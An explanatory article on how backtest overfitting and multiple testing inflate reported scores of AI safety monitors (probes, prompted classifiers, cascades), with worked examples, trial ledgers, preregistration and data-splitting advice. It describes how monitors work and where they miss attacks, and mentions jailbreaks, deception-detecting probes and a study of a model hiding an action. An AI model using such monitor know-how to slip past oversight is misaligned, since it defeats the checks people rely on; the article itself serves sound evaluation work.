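# Backtest overfitting and multiple testing in the development of AI safety monitors

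## What a safety monitor is, and why the best of many scores is too high

Backtest overfitting is an error in quantitative finance in which an analyst tests many versions of a trading strategy on past prices, keeps the one with the highest score and treats that score as a forecast, although part of it is luck. Developers of safety monitors for AI systems similarly test many designs on a fixed set of examples and report the best one. Statisticians call the wider problem multiple testing. Each additional test makes it more likely that at least one result will look impressive by chance.

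A safety monitor, also called a detector or safety classifier, is a classifier that reads an AI model's inputs, its outputs or the numbers it computes in between, and flags cases that look harmful. Companies use monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not proved robust enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites this problem in explaining why Google DeepMind added monitors to its Gemini models. When a monitor flags a case, the company can stop the reply or send the conversation to a stricter check.

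### The main kinds of monitor

The kind of monitor that needs the least computation is the probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, which are lists of numbers the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The language model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model on the same token takes about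 8 billion.

A prompted language model is a second, general-purpose model that receives the text with written instructions and outputs whether the text is harmful. It needs no training for the task, but Kramár and colleagues point out that it can double the cost of a service if it is about as capable as the model it monitors. Developers can instead fine-tune a language model, often a small one, on labelled examples so that it only classifies text. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are trained classifiers of this kind.

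A cascade combines a monitor that uses little compute with one that uses more. In Kramár and colleagues' version, a probe passes low-scoring requests and flags high-scoring ones by itself, and a prompted language model classifies those in between. In Anthropic's cascade, a probe runs on every exchange, and a trained classifier runs only on those the probe marks as suspicious. During a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

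Which kind does best depends on the task. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict an unethical act from the innocent-looking steps that lead up to it. Its main score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. Three Qwen3Guard classifiers scored between 0.18 and 0.26, a linear probe 0.77 and a prompted Gemma model 0.84. But in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), a probe did better than a prompted model, finding 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions compared with 72.7%. Because developers have little evidence in advance about which design will work best, they have good reason to try many. Alfano and colleagues compared six probe architectures, and for those competing with their own design they also searched over settings and which layer to read.

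### Measuring a monitor when attacks are rare

Most monitors produce a score and flag a case when the score exceeds a threshold that the developer picks. The detection rate (true positive rate) is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate (false positive rate) is the share of benign cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged. A detection rate therefore means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate, and a fair comparison of monitors holds the false-alarm rate fixed. Alfano and colleagues set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of benign sessions in their validation data, the data they used to choose among designs.

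AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a monitor's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. On a set of isolated cybersecurity requests, Alfano and colleagues' probe had a higher AUROC than a prompted DeepSeek model (0.962 against 0.953). When they counted only false-alarm rates below 10%, the DeepSeek model scored higher (0.893 against 0.867, on a rescaled version of the measure).

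Low false-alarm rates matter because nearly all traffic is benign. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical deployment of 100,000 interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks. If 0.1% of the interactions, or 100, are attacks, the defence catches 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 99,900 benign interactions, it raises 999 false alarms, and only 8% of its alarms are real. Catching every attack would raise that share, called precision, to just 9%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%.

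In general, if a fraction π of cases is harmful, D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

Setting precision to one half gives D/F = (1 − π)/π. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, points out that at a base rate of 1%, flags are right half the time only if the detection rate is at least 99 times the false-alarm rate. Since D cannot exceed 100%, F must be about 1% or lower.

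Published evaluations tend to hide this. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal behaviour in AI agents' records. In the test sets that mixed attacks with benign cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. One detector they trained themselves had a respectable-sounding AUROC of 0.879 but a false-alarm rate of 19%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, was 11.7% when calculated with ordinary benign sessions and 3.9% with "hard negatives", the benchmark's more difficult harmless cases.

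### Backtests and the missing number of trials

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have done on past data. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the strategy's mean excess return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Excess return is the return above that of a risk-free asset, such as a government note. If a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, its average yearly excess return is as large as the typical swing in that return.

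Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu (2014) showed in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* how easily a researcher can obtain a good Sharpe ratio. If ten strategies with no skill, whose true Sharpe ratio is zero, are tested on one year of data, the best has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57. The researchers also generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 versions of a simple monthly trading rule, varying the day to buy or sell, how long to hold and when to cut losses. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard significance test that did not account for the other versions put the probability that this version had no real merit below 1%.

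They complain that investors almost never learn how many versions the researcher tried, and that without that number nobody can assess the risk of overfitting. They compare the practice to an old fraud, and Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) give a numerical example of it in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*. An adviser writes to 10,240 people, telling half that a stock will rise and half that it will fall, and each month writes again only to those who received the correct forecast. After ten rounds, ten people have seen ten correct predictions in a row. The same paper presents a program that searches for the best rule on random prices and then tests that rule on new ones. Over 400 runs, the winning rules' Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 on the prices used for the search and on zero on the new prices.

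The mathematics is solid, and the simulations agree with it. The claim about practice is weaker because the 2014 authors suspect that a large proportion of published backtests mislead, but did not count the trials behind any sample of them. Some later work does report the number of trials. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a study of trading strategies found with language models, gets this number from a trial ledger, which records every distinct strategy its search evaluated.

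### Fifty designs and 400 attacks

The same arithmetic applies to monitors. In an invented example, a team tries 50 monitor designs on 400 attack transcripts and 3,000 benign ones, and compares all designs at the same false-alarm rate. The baseline catches 280 attacks (70%), and the best design catches 304 (76%). The team wants to report a gain of six percentage points.

Suppose, though, that all 50 designs are equally good and that each would catch 70% of an endless supply of similar attacks. A design's measured rate on any particular 400 will still differ from 70%, because the sample happens to hold more or fewer of the attacks that the design can catch. The typical difference, called the standard error, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or about 2.3 percentage points. A single design would seldom reach 75%. But if the designs' errors are independent, the highest of the 50 rates will be on average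 about 2.25 standard errors above the true rate, which is 70 + 2.25 × 2.3, or about 75%, roughly 301 attacks. In this invented case, the best of 50 equally good designs would catch only about three fewer attacks than the team's winner, and its rate would fall back to 70% on new attacks.

The expected best score rises slowly with the number of designs, from about 73.5% for ten to about 77.4% for a thousand. It falls as the number of attack transcripts grows. Four times as many transcripts would halve the standard error and lower the expected best score of 50 designs to about 72.6%.

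Both assumptions are too simple. Real designs read the same 400 transcripts and tend to miss the same attacks, so their scores rise and fall together, and luck raises the best score less than it would among 50 independent designs. Real designs also differ in quality, so picking the top scorer gives a better design on average, but its score is still too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) borrows a formula from animal breeding to estimate the winner's true lead. The expected true lead over the average candidate is the measured lead multiplied by the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. If the 50 invented designs average 70%, the winner scores 76%, and half of the variance is real, the winner's expected lead on new attacks is three points.

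That paper also shows that a team can fool itself even when it isn't comparing several designs. Suppose a proposed change makes a system worse by one standard error, and the team adopts it only if it measures as an improvement. When the team does adopt it, the measurement is on average about 1.5 standard errors too favourable.

The upward bias in a winning score is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the prize. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that luck inflates the top score on 14 language-model benchmarks by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. The estimate is 0.9 points for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, based on a comparison of 173 models. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. To check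 the method, the researchers ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average, and the paper's correction for the bias reduced the error to 0.73. The paper studied models rather than monitors, but choosing the monitor with the highest detection rate has the same effect, because a detection rate is also an average over a limited number of cases.

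### Four errors that share the name overfitting

People use the word overfitting for several different mistakes, and a precaution against one may do nothing about another.

Fitting a model's parameters to noise happens within a single design. A probe with thousands of weights and too few training examples can learn accidents of those examples and then do much worse on new ones. Developers routinely check for this. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes showed at most mild overfitting on validation data, even after a thousand passes through the training set. That is reassuring about each probe individually, but it doesn't show how much luck contributed to the best score among many probes.

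The mistake in the invented example is choosing among designs by their noisy scores. Even if all 50 designs avoided the first problem because each was scored on transcripts it had never trained on, the highest score would still be inflated. Holding data back does not remove this inflation by itself. Bailey, Ger and colleagues note that the hold-out method does not account for the number of trials, so a researcher who tries enough strategies will find one that has no skill but does well on both the design data and the held-out data.

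Testing many hypotheses corrupts a yes-or-no claim rather than the size of a score. A significance test at the 5% level gives a false positive in one case out of twenty when there is nothing to find. Say the invented team compares its design with the baseline separately on 20 attack families. If the design is no better on any of them and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one "significant" improvement is 64%. Reporting only that family is p-hacking, which the textbook section *The Dangers of Backtesting* treats as the general form of the backtest problem. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect.)

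A developer adapts a design to a test set by repeatedly scoring it, changing it in response to the score and scoring it again on the same data. Each round fits the design a little more closely to the peculiarities of that data, until the test data "has indirectly become part of the training data", as *The Dangers of Backtesting* puts it. Automatic prompt search does this quickly by generating instructions for a language model, scoring them on benchmark questions and refining the better ones. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that get confused in such a search, and whose answers agree only if there was no search: which prompt looked best on the benchmark questions, and how well the whole procedure of searching and then deploying would do on new ones.

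Adaptation and the winner's curse often occur together, but they can occur separately. Xu and colleagues observe that the winner's curse persists on private benchmarks that no developer can tune to, because it comes from sampling noise. Scoring fifty designs once each is enough to produce it, even if all of them were fixed in advance.

### From trading strategies to monitor designs

Most parts of a trading search have a counterpart in a monitor search.

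| Trading search | Monitor search |
|---|---|
| Strategy: a rule and its settings | Design: an architecture, a layer, a prompt, a mix of training data |
| Return on one day | Result on one example: caught or missed, flagged or let through |
| Sharpe ratio | Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, or AUROC |
| Backtest on past prices | Evaluation on stored transcripts |
| Years of price data | Number of attack and benign transcripts |
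| Market period | Attack family |
| Live trading | Deployment |

In both finance and monitor development, the amount of data limits how many configurations a researcher can safely try. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues calculate that with five years of prices, a researcher should try no more than 45 independent configurations. Beyond that, the best one is expected to show an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 even if none has any skill. For a monitor, the limit depends on the number of attack transcripts.

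Attack families correspond to market periods because the results within each succeed or fail together. A strategy that made money while prices rose may lose it when they drop, and a monitor that catches a short harmful request may miss the same request inside a very long document. Kramár and colleagues therefore report errors separately for five groups of attacks, including multi-turn conversations, long inputs and known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), and for four groups of benign traffic. Four hundred transcripts from three attack families may provide much less evidence than 400 independent transcripts would, just as ten years of prices provide less evidence if nine of those years belong to one boom.

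The case for applying finance's corrections to monitors rests on this shared structure, and the evidence for those corrections comes from trading. The argument should hold for luck in choosing a winner, which arises whenever someone picks the highest of several noisy scores, but no such correction can account for attacks unlike any in the sample. One correction, deflation, compares the winning score with the best score that luck alone would be expected to produce in the same number of trials. It therefore needs the number of trials, which Bailey, Borwein and colleagues found missing. For a monitor, a trial is any evaluation of a design on data that can influence the choice, so the count includes the prompt wordings, layers and training mixes that the team scored and discarded.

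## Recording every design choice and counting the trials

A team that builds a monitor makes many choices that could reasonably have gone another way, which statisticians call researcher degrees of freedom. Some change the monitor and others change only how the team scores it, but any of them can raise the reported result. The table lists the usual choices, with a few options for each in an invented project.

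| Choice | Alternatives | Options in the invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Which of the language model's layers a probe reads | 4 |
| Pooling over tokens | Last token, average, learned weighting | 3 |
| Architecture | Linear probe, or a neural network in one of two sizes | 3 |
| Prompt wording | Instructions for a prompted monitor, or for generating a probe's training data | 3 |
| Training mixture | Shares of synthetic, staged and real transcripts | 3 |
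| Random seed | Starting point of training | 3 |
| Label rule | Whether a half-finished attack counts as harmful | 2 |
| Excluded data | Whether to drop very long transcripts | 2 |
| Metric | Detection rate or AUROC | 2 |
| False-alarm target | 0.1%, 1% or 5% | 3 |
| Baseline | Older monitor with default settings, or retuned | 2 |

The options in the first six rows combine to give 972 different monitors. The next four rows give 24 ways of scoring each monitor, and the two treatments of the baseline bring the total to 46,656 results that the team could report. No team would compute them all. The 50 designs in the invented example are about 5% of the 972 monitors.

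Teams can easily overlook the baseline when recording design choices, because changing it doesn't change the new monitor. If a team tries 50 versions of its own design but runs the older monitor once with default settings, part of the reported gain may come from tuning that would have improved the older monitor too. In a fair comparison, both monitors get a similar number of trials, or the team at least reports how many each had.

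### What published probe papers searched

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) searched widely for probes that detect deception. They trained each probe on the activations of a language model stating simple facts, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. Their 57 pairs of instructions, 12 sets of facts, five rules for which tokens to use and three layers gave 10,260 possible combinations. They trained 2,000 probes and ran an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among the choices that produced it. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation, the layer for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the token rule for 0.6%. When they repeated the analysis on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. A developer who logged layers and architectures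 but not instructions would have no record of the choice that affected scores most.

The paper is partly unclear about which data the team used for the sweep. In the text, the team reports scoring the 2,000 probes on validation data, with 50 examples from each of three evaluation sets, but in a figure caption they refer to the evaluation sets themselves. They also state that they never reused the validation examples for evaluation. But one of the three sets, AI Liar, has only 54 examples in the paper's table, which would leave four for evaluation.

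The team then chose probes in two ways and compared both with a baseline, a single probe that used an instruction pair from an earlier paper. The baseline's average AUROC over ten evaluation sets was 0.689. Using the validation examples to pick one all-round probe raised the average to 0.721. Picking the deception-specific probe that scored highest on each evaluation set, and scoring it on that same set, raised the average to 0.797.

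The researchers rightly call 0.797 a post-hoc ceiling, because it includes selection luck, which is larger on smaller sets. With AI Liar's 54 examples, the standard error of an AUROC near chance is about 0.08, so the best of 16 equally good probes with independent errors would beat the average by about 0.14. The same calculation gives 0.07 for MASK known facts, which has about 200 examples. The measured gain on that set was 0.323, far too much for luck to explain. The researchers also chose a probe on one half of each set and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, against 6% by chance, so the probes do differ. But these ranks alone don't show how much of the average gain of 0.108 would remain on new data.

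Other recent papers choose the layer without using the evaluation data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared five types of probe on three behaviours in a model with 32 layers, which allows 160 combinations per behaviour. They chose the layer by cross-validation on the training data, repeatedly training on most of it and scoring the probe on the rest. They also trained one type of probe from three seeds and averaged the scores instead of picking the best seed. But the 160 combinations don't include some of their other choices. For example, they reused an earlier study's data on high-stakes conversations but dropped the formatting tokens that the study had kept, because these made up 53% of a training example and diluted the signal.

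Selecting a probe's layer on held-out data guards against overfitting only in the choice of layer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined eight lie-detection probes that differ mainly in their training data, and each failed at least one of three new tests for misleading cues. The researchers selected layers on validation data held out from the training set. But they designed their own probe in response to the older probes' failures, adding training answers that conflict with an instruction, and then scored it on the same three tests. It passed all three, which is good evidence that the new training data fixed known faults, but weaker evidence that the probe would pass a fourth test that nobody had in mind while building it.

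### Why untried alternatives count

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain how a choice can bias a result even if the researcher ran only one analysis. They think deliberate p-hacking is less common than cases where a researcher looks at the data and runs a single reasonable test, but would have run a different and equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. They write this as T(y; φ(y)), where T is the test, y is the data and φ stands for the choices about coding, exclusions and comparisons. Because φ depends on y, the researcher had several chances to report a good result.

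One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 study of men's upper-body strength and their views on redistributing wealth. The researchers reported that the effect they were looking for was not significant among American subjects on the full survey scale, but became significant after they removed two questions they judged unreliable for Americans. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but they object to taking the p-value at face value afterwards. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, adds that cleaning the data creates forks in the same way as choosing the test.

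Monitor developers face the same temptation when they check labels. Suppose the invented team reads the 96 attacks that its winning monitor missed and finds 20 in which the attacker gave up halfway. It removes them, and the detection rate rises from 304 out of 400 (76%) to 304 out of 380 (80%). If abandoned attacks are equally common among the 304 that the monitor caught, the team should remove about 63 of those too, which leaves 241 out of 317, or 76% again. In that case, the four-point gain came entirely from checking only the missed attacks, even though the team ran one analysis and had a good reason for each deletion.

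Gelman and Loken argue that analyses a researcher never ran still matter, because a p-value describes what would happen if the data were drawn again and so depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. The bias in a detection rate depends on this too. Gelman and Loken also say that when real differences are large, samples are large and measurements are precise, a few data-dependent choices won't change the conclusion. A monitor that gains 30 points on thousands of attacks therefore needs less protection against this bias than one that gains six points on 400.

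### The trial ledger

*A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019) identifies disclosure of the discarded results as the key to correcting for selection. A team can only disclose results it has kept, so it needs a trial ledger. For a monitor, each entry should hold the date, the code version, every setting in the table above (including the seed and the full text of any prompt), the versions of the training and evaluation data, and the monitor's score on every transcript. The per-transcript scores take up the most space but are the most useful part, because the team can use them to compute a different metric later and needs them to find out how similar two designs are. The ledger should also include abandoned runs if anyone saw a score from them.

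People don't reliably record every trial by hand. Glancing at the score of a half-trained probe doesn't feel like a trial, but it may lead the team to drop an idea. The evaluation software should therefore log each trial before it shows the score.

Recent work on AI-driven trading research records every trial automatically. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, the language model that searches for strategies cannot run its own code and must build each strategy from a fixed set of commands. A single evaluation function scores every valid strategy and records it in the ledger, so no strategy can get a score without being counted. In one search of 100 proposals, the system rejected one as invalid and evaluated 99, and a few reference strategies brought the ledger to 102 trials. A sequel by the same researcher, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), adds an audit program that recomputes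 every accounting decision from the recorded scores and requires an exact match. All 53 audited searches passed. The audit can check what the system did with the language model's proposals, but it cannot regenerate the proposals themselves.

In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict share prices from news. They kept three append-only logs, which recorded every variant they evaluated, every access to the test data and their spending on commercial models. The spending log is a useful check on the variant log, because it includes charges for runs that the variant log may have missed.

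A monitor team could copy the arrangement by keeping the validation labels on a server and releasing scores through one function. If researchers can load the labels into their own notebooks, the ledger will include only the trials they remember to record. Gençay sees nothing specific to finance in the design but has not tested it elsewhere. Even a perfect ledger leaves out other people's trials. Bajwa and Poesio, for instance, took the settings for their logistic-regression probes from an earlier paper instead of searching for their own, so their count excludes any trials used to choose those settings.

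### Private variants on a public leaderboard

A dispute about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, shows why outsiders need to know how many variants a developer tried. Visitors vote for the better of two anonymous replies, and the votes determine each model's rating. A developer could test variants privately and publish the score of only the one it released. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tracked models on the site from January to March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

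They also submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the site, objected that the gap is ordinary noise because the two uncertainty ranges overlap. That is true, and because the gap is noise, picking the higher score is misleading.

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation is hard to use because they report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new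 votes arrive. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates luck from real differences between variants, which a leaderboard is supposed to help developers find. LMArena simulated identical submissions using real data from the site, so its figure is the better estimate of luck alone.

LMArena also denies that the practice was secret, since it published its policy in March 2024 on testing unreleased models. Readers could not learn from the policy how many variants had been tested to get a particular score. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every result and to cap private variants, for example at three at a time. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may instead still test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately, but the site marks the released model's score as preliminary until it has collected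 enough fresh votes.

On Chatbot Arena, new votes remove the luck from the winner's score. Most monitor evaluations use a fixed set of transcripts, so no new data corrects a lucky result. Readers of a monitor paper therefore need to know how many variants were tested more than readers of Chatbot Arena do.

### From nominal to effective trials

The number of entries in a ledger (the nominal count) usually overestimates selection luck, because similar designs tend to miss the same attacks. The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would produce as much selection luck as the correlated trials did.

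A monitor team can estimate the effective number of independent trials from the per-transcript results. For each design, it records a 1 for every attack caught and a 0 for every attack missed, with all designs at the same false-alarm rate, and then computes the correlation between each pair of designs. This is the right correlation to use because a detection rate is the average of those ones and zeros. If the transcripts are independent draws and the thresholds are fixed, the chance errors in two designs' detection rates have the same correlation as their results on a single transcript. The team then groups designs whose correlation exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.8, and counts the groups.

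Natarajan and colleagues carried out most of these steps on real probes, although they wanted to understand the probes rather than count trials. They correlated the scores of 23 probes trained with different instructions and found five clusters. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, had pairwise correlations of 0.84 to 0.97, while the probe for counterfeit evidence formed its own cluster. They calculated the correlations on honest and deceptive examples together, so two accurate probes would correlate partly because both were right. A team counting trials for a detection rate should calculate them on the attacks only.

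In finance, Gençay measured the effective number of trials in searches that each ran about 100 nominal trials. A method that uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix to estimate how many independent patterns of returns the strategies contain gave 6 to 8. The Kish formula, which uses only the average correlation, gave 10 to 32, and a count of distinct trading hypotheses gave 22 to 44. Much of the overlap came from near-copies. In the full-length searches by GPT-4.1, typically more than 60% of the strategies had returns that correlated at 0.95 or more with those of an earlier strategy.

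These methods answer slightly different questions, and the choice between them affects the result. The Kish formula is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the nominal count and ρ the average correlation. Suppose every pair of the 50 invented designs correlates at 0.5. The formula gives about 2. But the part of the luck that all 50 designs share raises or lowers every score together and doesn't help any of them win. Only the remaining part matters, so the expected lead of the best design shrinks from 2.25 standard errors to 2.25 × √(1 − 0.5), or about 1.6. Eleven independent designs would produce the same lead. In this case the Kish formula would make the team far too confident. Counting clusters has its own weakness: with all correlations at 0.5, a cut-off of 0.8 gives 50 clusters and a cut-off of 0.4 gives one.

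With 11 effective trials instead of 50, luck would lift the best of the equally good invented designs to about 73.6%, or 295 attacks, rather than 301. The team's 304 would then beat that benchmark by 9 attacks instead of 3. Because the effective count can depend so much on the method, the team should report the nominal count alongside a range of effective counts, and treat a result as solid only if it holds up under the nominal count. Gençay uses the nominal count while a search is running, partly because submitting near-copies could otherwise make the search's target easier to reach.

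### Preregistering the test of a monitor

Neither count includes the choices a team would have made if the data had looked different. Preregistration addresses these by having the team write down its planned analysis before seeing the data and store the document where nobody can change it unnoticed.

A design fixed in advance also needs a lower score to be convincing. Suppose again that every design truly catches 70% of attacks. A single design, chosen before anyone has seen the 400 transcripts, will score above 73.8% only one time in twenty. The best of 50 independent designs will score above 77.1% equally often. A result of 76% is therefore strong evidence for the single design but weak evidence for the best of 50. *What survives honest evaluation?* derives the same result for trading strategies, where the correction for searching disappears if there is only one trial and the strategy faces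 an ordinary significance test.

The lower bar applies only to data that played no part in choosing the design. The invented team can try as many designs as it likes on its 400 transcripts, then preregister a single test of the winner on new ones. If it tries 50 designs, the winner's score on the original 400 does not qualify for the lower bar, even if the team preregisters that design before citing the score.

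The plan should name the monitor and the baseline, and give the settings and tuning effort for each. It should also fix the label and exclusion rules, the metric, the false-alarm target, how the threshold will be set and the smallest gain that will count as success. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), a study of language models, also fixes the wording of the claim for each possible outcome, including failure. It reports the pilot results that shaped the design, which would otherwise be hidden trials.

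Software can enforce much of this. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), which compares image and text models, keeps its plan in a file that lists the hypotheses, statistics, decision rules, models, seed and rule for choosing layers. The researcher recorded the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and the main analysis will not run if the hash doesn't match. The plan stayed on the researcher's own computer, so the paper does not call it a preregistration. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), which repeats an AI-safety experiment on whether a model hides one of its actions, uses a public repository, so outsiders can check from the site's activity log that the plan came before the results.

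Plans still go wrong, and a dated list of deviations lets readers judge how much each one matters. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models trained on fluid simulations, amended its plan seven minutes after committing it. No evaluations had been run yet, so the change could not have favoured a result. A more worrying case is *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), whose plan had two clauses that contradicted each other about whether one experiment could use the test data before the freeze. The experiment went ahead, and the paper labels it retrospective and lists every later use of the test data.

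A monitor team should still explore its results, perhaps by breaking them down by attack family, trying other thresholds or reading the missed attacks. It can publish what it finds as long as it labels the findings exploratory. Gelman and Loken say that in their own work they have often thought of an interaction only after looking at the data, and Gelman writes that a single preregistered comparison is not his preferred solution. An exploratory finding, such as an unexpected weakness against long transcripts, can become the preregistered hypothesis for the next batch of data.

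Preregistration doesn't make a hypothesis more likely to be true. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, a trading rule that a human had specified in advance received almost no correction for searching, then lost 13% over nine years of held-out data. Dehkordi and colleagues measured their main signal as the correlation between forecasts and price moves. It was 0.055 and 0.065 in two validation quarters but fell to 0.020 on the 2026 test data, which they opened once after freezing the plan. None of their five primary hypotheses held up.

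## Splitting the data and setting the alarm threshold

A preregistered test only works on data that had no influence on the design, so a team has to divide its transcripts before it trains anything. Developing a monitor requires splitting them into four parts. The table shows how the hypothetical team might divide 2,000 attack transcripts and 18,000 benign ones. The 400 attacks and 3,000 benign cases from the earlier examples serve as the validation set.

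| Part | Purpose | Invented contents |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Fitting each design's weights | 1,200 attacks, 9,000 benign |
| Validation set | Choosing among the 50 designs | 400 attacks, 3,000 benign |
| Calibration set | Setting the winner's alarm threshold | 3,000 benign |
| Sealed test set | Measuring the finished monitor | 400 attacks, 3,000 benign |

The team then works in this order:

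1. Tag every transcript with its attack family, template, source and the model that generated it.
2. Assign whole groups of related transcripts to the four parts at random, and store the sealed labels where nobody on the team can load them.
3. Train every design on the training set, score it on the validation set and log the score in the trial ledger.
4. Choose the winner. If the team wants to retrain it on the training and validation sets together, it should do so now, because retraining changes a monitor's scores and an old threshold would no longer fit.
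5. Set the threshold on the calibration set without changing the design.
6. Write down the design, threshold and metric, open the sealed test set, and report the detection and false-alarm rates whatever they turn out to be.

If the team then uses the result to improve the design, the test set is no longer sealed, and testing on it again requires the precautions for reusing a test set.

The team needs a separate calibration set, even though the validation set already contains 3,000 benign cases, because the search distorts the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate. To compare the 50 designs fairly, the team gives each a provisional threshold that flags 30 of the 3,000 benign validation cases, or 1%. The true false-alarm rate at that threshold typically differs from 1% by about 0.18 percentage points. A design whose threshold is slightly too low will catch extra attacks on the validation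 set and raise extra false alarms on new traffic. The search favours such designs because the extra attacks increase their scores, while the extra false alarms don't appear in the validation results. Resetting the threshold on the calibration set's fresh benign cases corrects this, and benign cases are usually easier to collect than attacks.

### Keeping related examples together

Assigning transcripts one by one fails when many of them are very similar. Suppose the 2,000 invented attacks came from 100 templates, with 20 attacks each, and the team put a random 60% into training. For every attack in the other parts, the training set would contain about 11 from the same template, and a probe could catch the attack by recognising the template's wording. The team would then be measuring how well the probe handles familiar templates, when it wanted to know about new ones. Keeping all the attacks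 from each template in the same part avoids this.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, took this precaution with probes that detect whether a language model's answer is correct. Their main data set, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They kept all the answers to a question on the same side of every split, so that a probe could not score well by remembering the question. They also computed the scaling of the activations from the training data alone, since any quantity estimated from test examples can leak information about them.

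A team has to decide how broad its groups should be, because their breadth determines what the score measures. Cho and colleagues trained a probe on one model's TruthfulQA answers, and it had an AUROC of 0.901 on new questions from the same set. On three other sets of questions it scored 0.720, 0.676 and 0.237, the last far worse than guessing. Grouping by question had shown that the probe worked on new TruthfulQA questions, but they had to hold out a whole source to find out whether it worked on a new one.

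Bajwa and Poesio ran into the same limit with deception. Each training pair presented one true fact under an honest and a deceptive instruction, and their cross-validation accounted for the pairing. But all the pairs followed a single template. The cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, which gave hardly any basis for choosing among those ten layers. At the layer they chose, no probe scored above 0.706 on a test set of role-playing scenarios written in a different format. The model's size may explain part of the drop, since an earlier study reached 0.964 on the same scenarios with a model about nine times larger. Still, nearly perfect selection scores across all ten layers are a sign that the folds are too alike.

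Financial analysts face a version of this problem when the training and test periods are next to each other in time. Suppose an analyst labels each day by whether the price rises over the following 20 days. The label for a training day ten days before the test period then depends partly on prices in the test period. Purging means deleting such days from the training data. An embargo also removes training days just after the test period, because their inputs, such as a 30-day average price, include prices from the test period.

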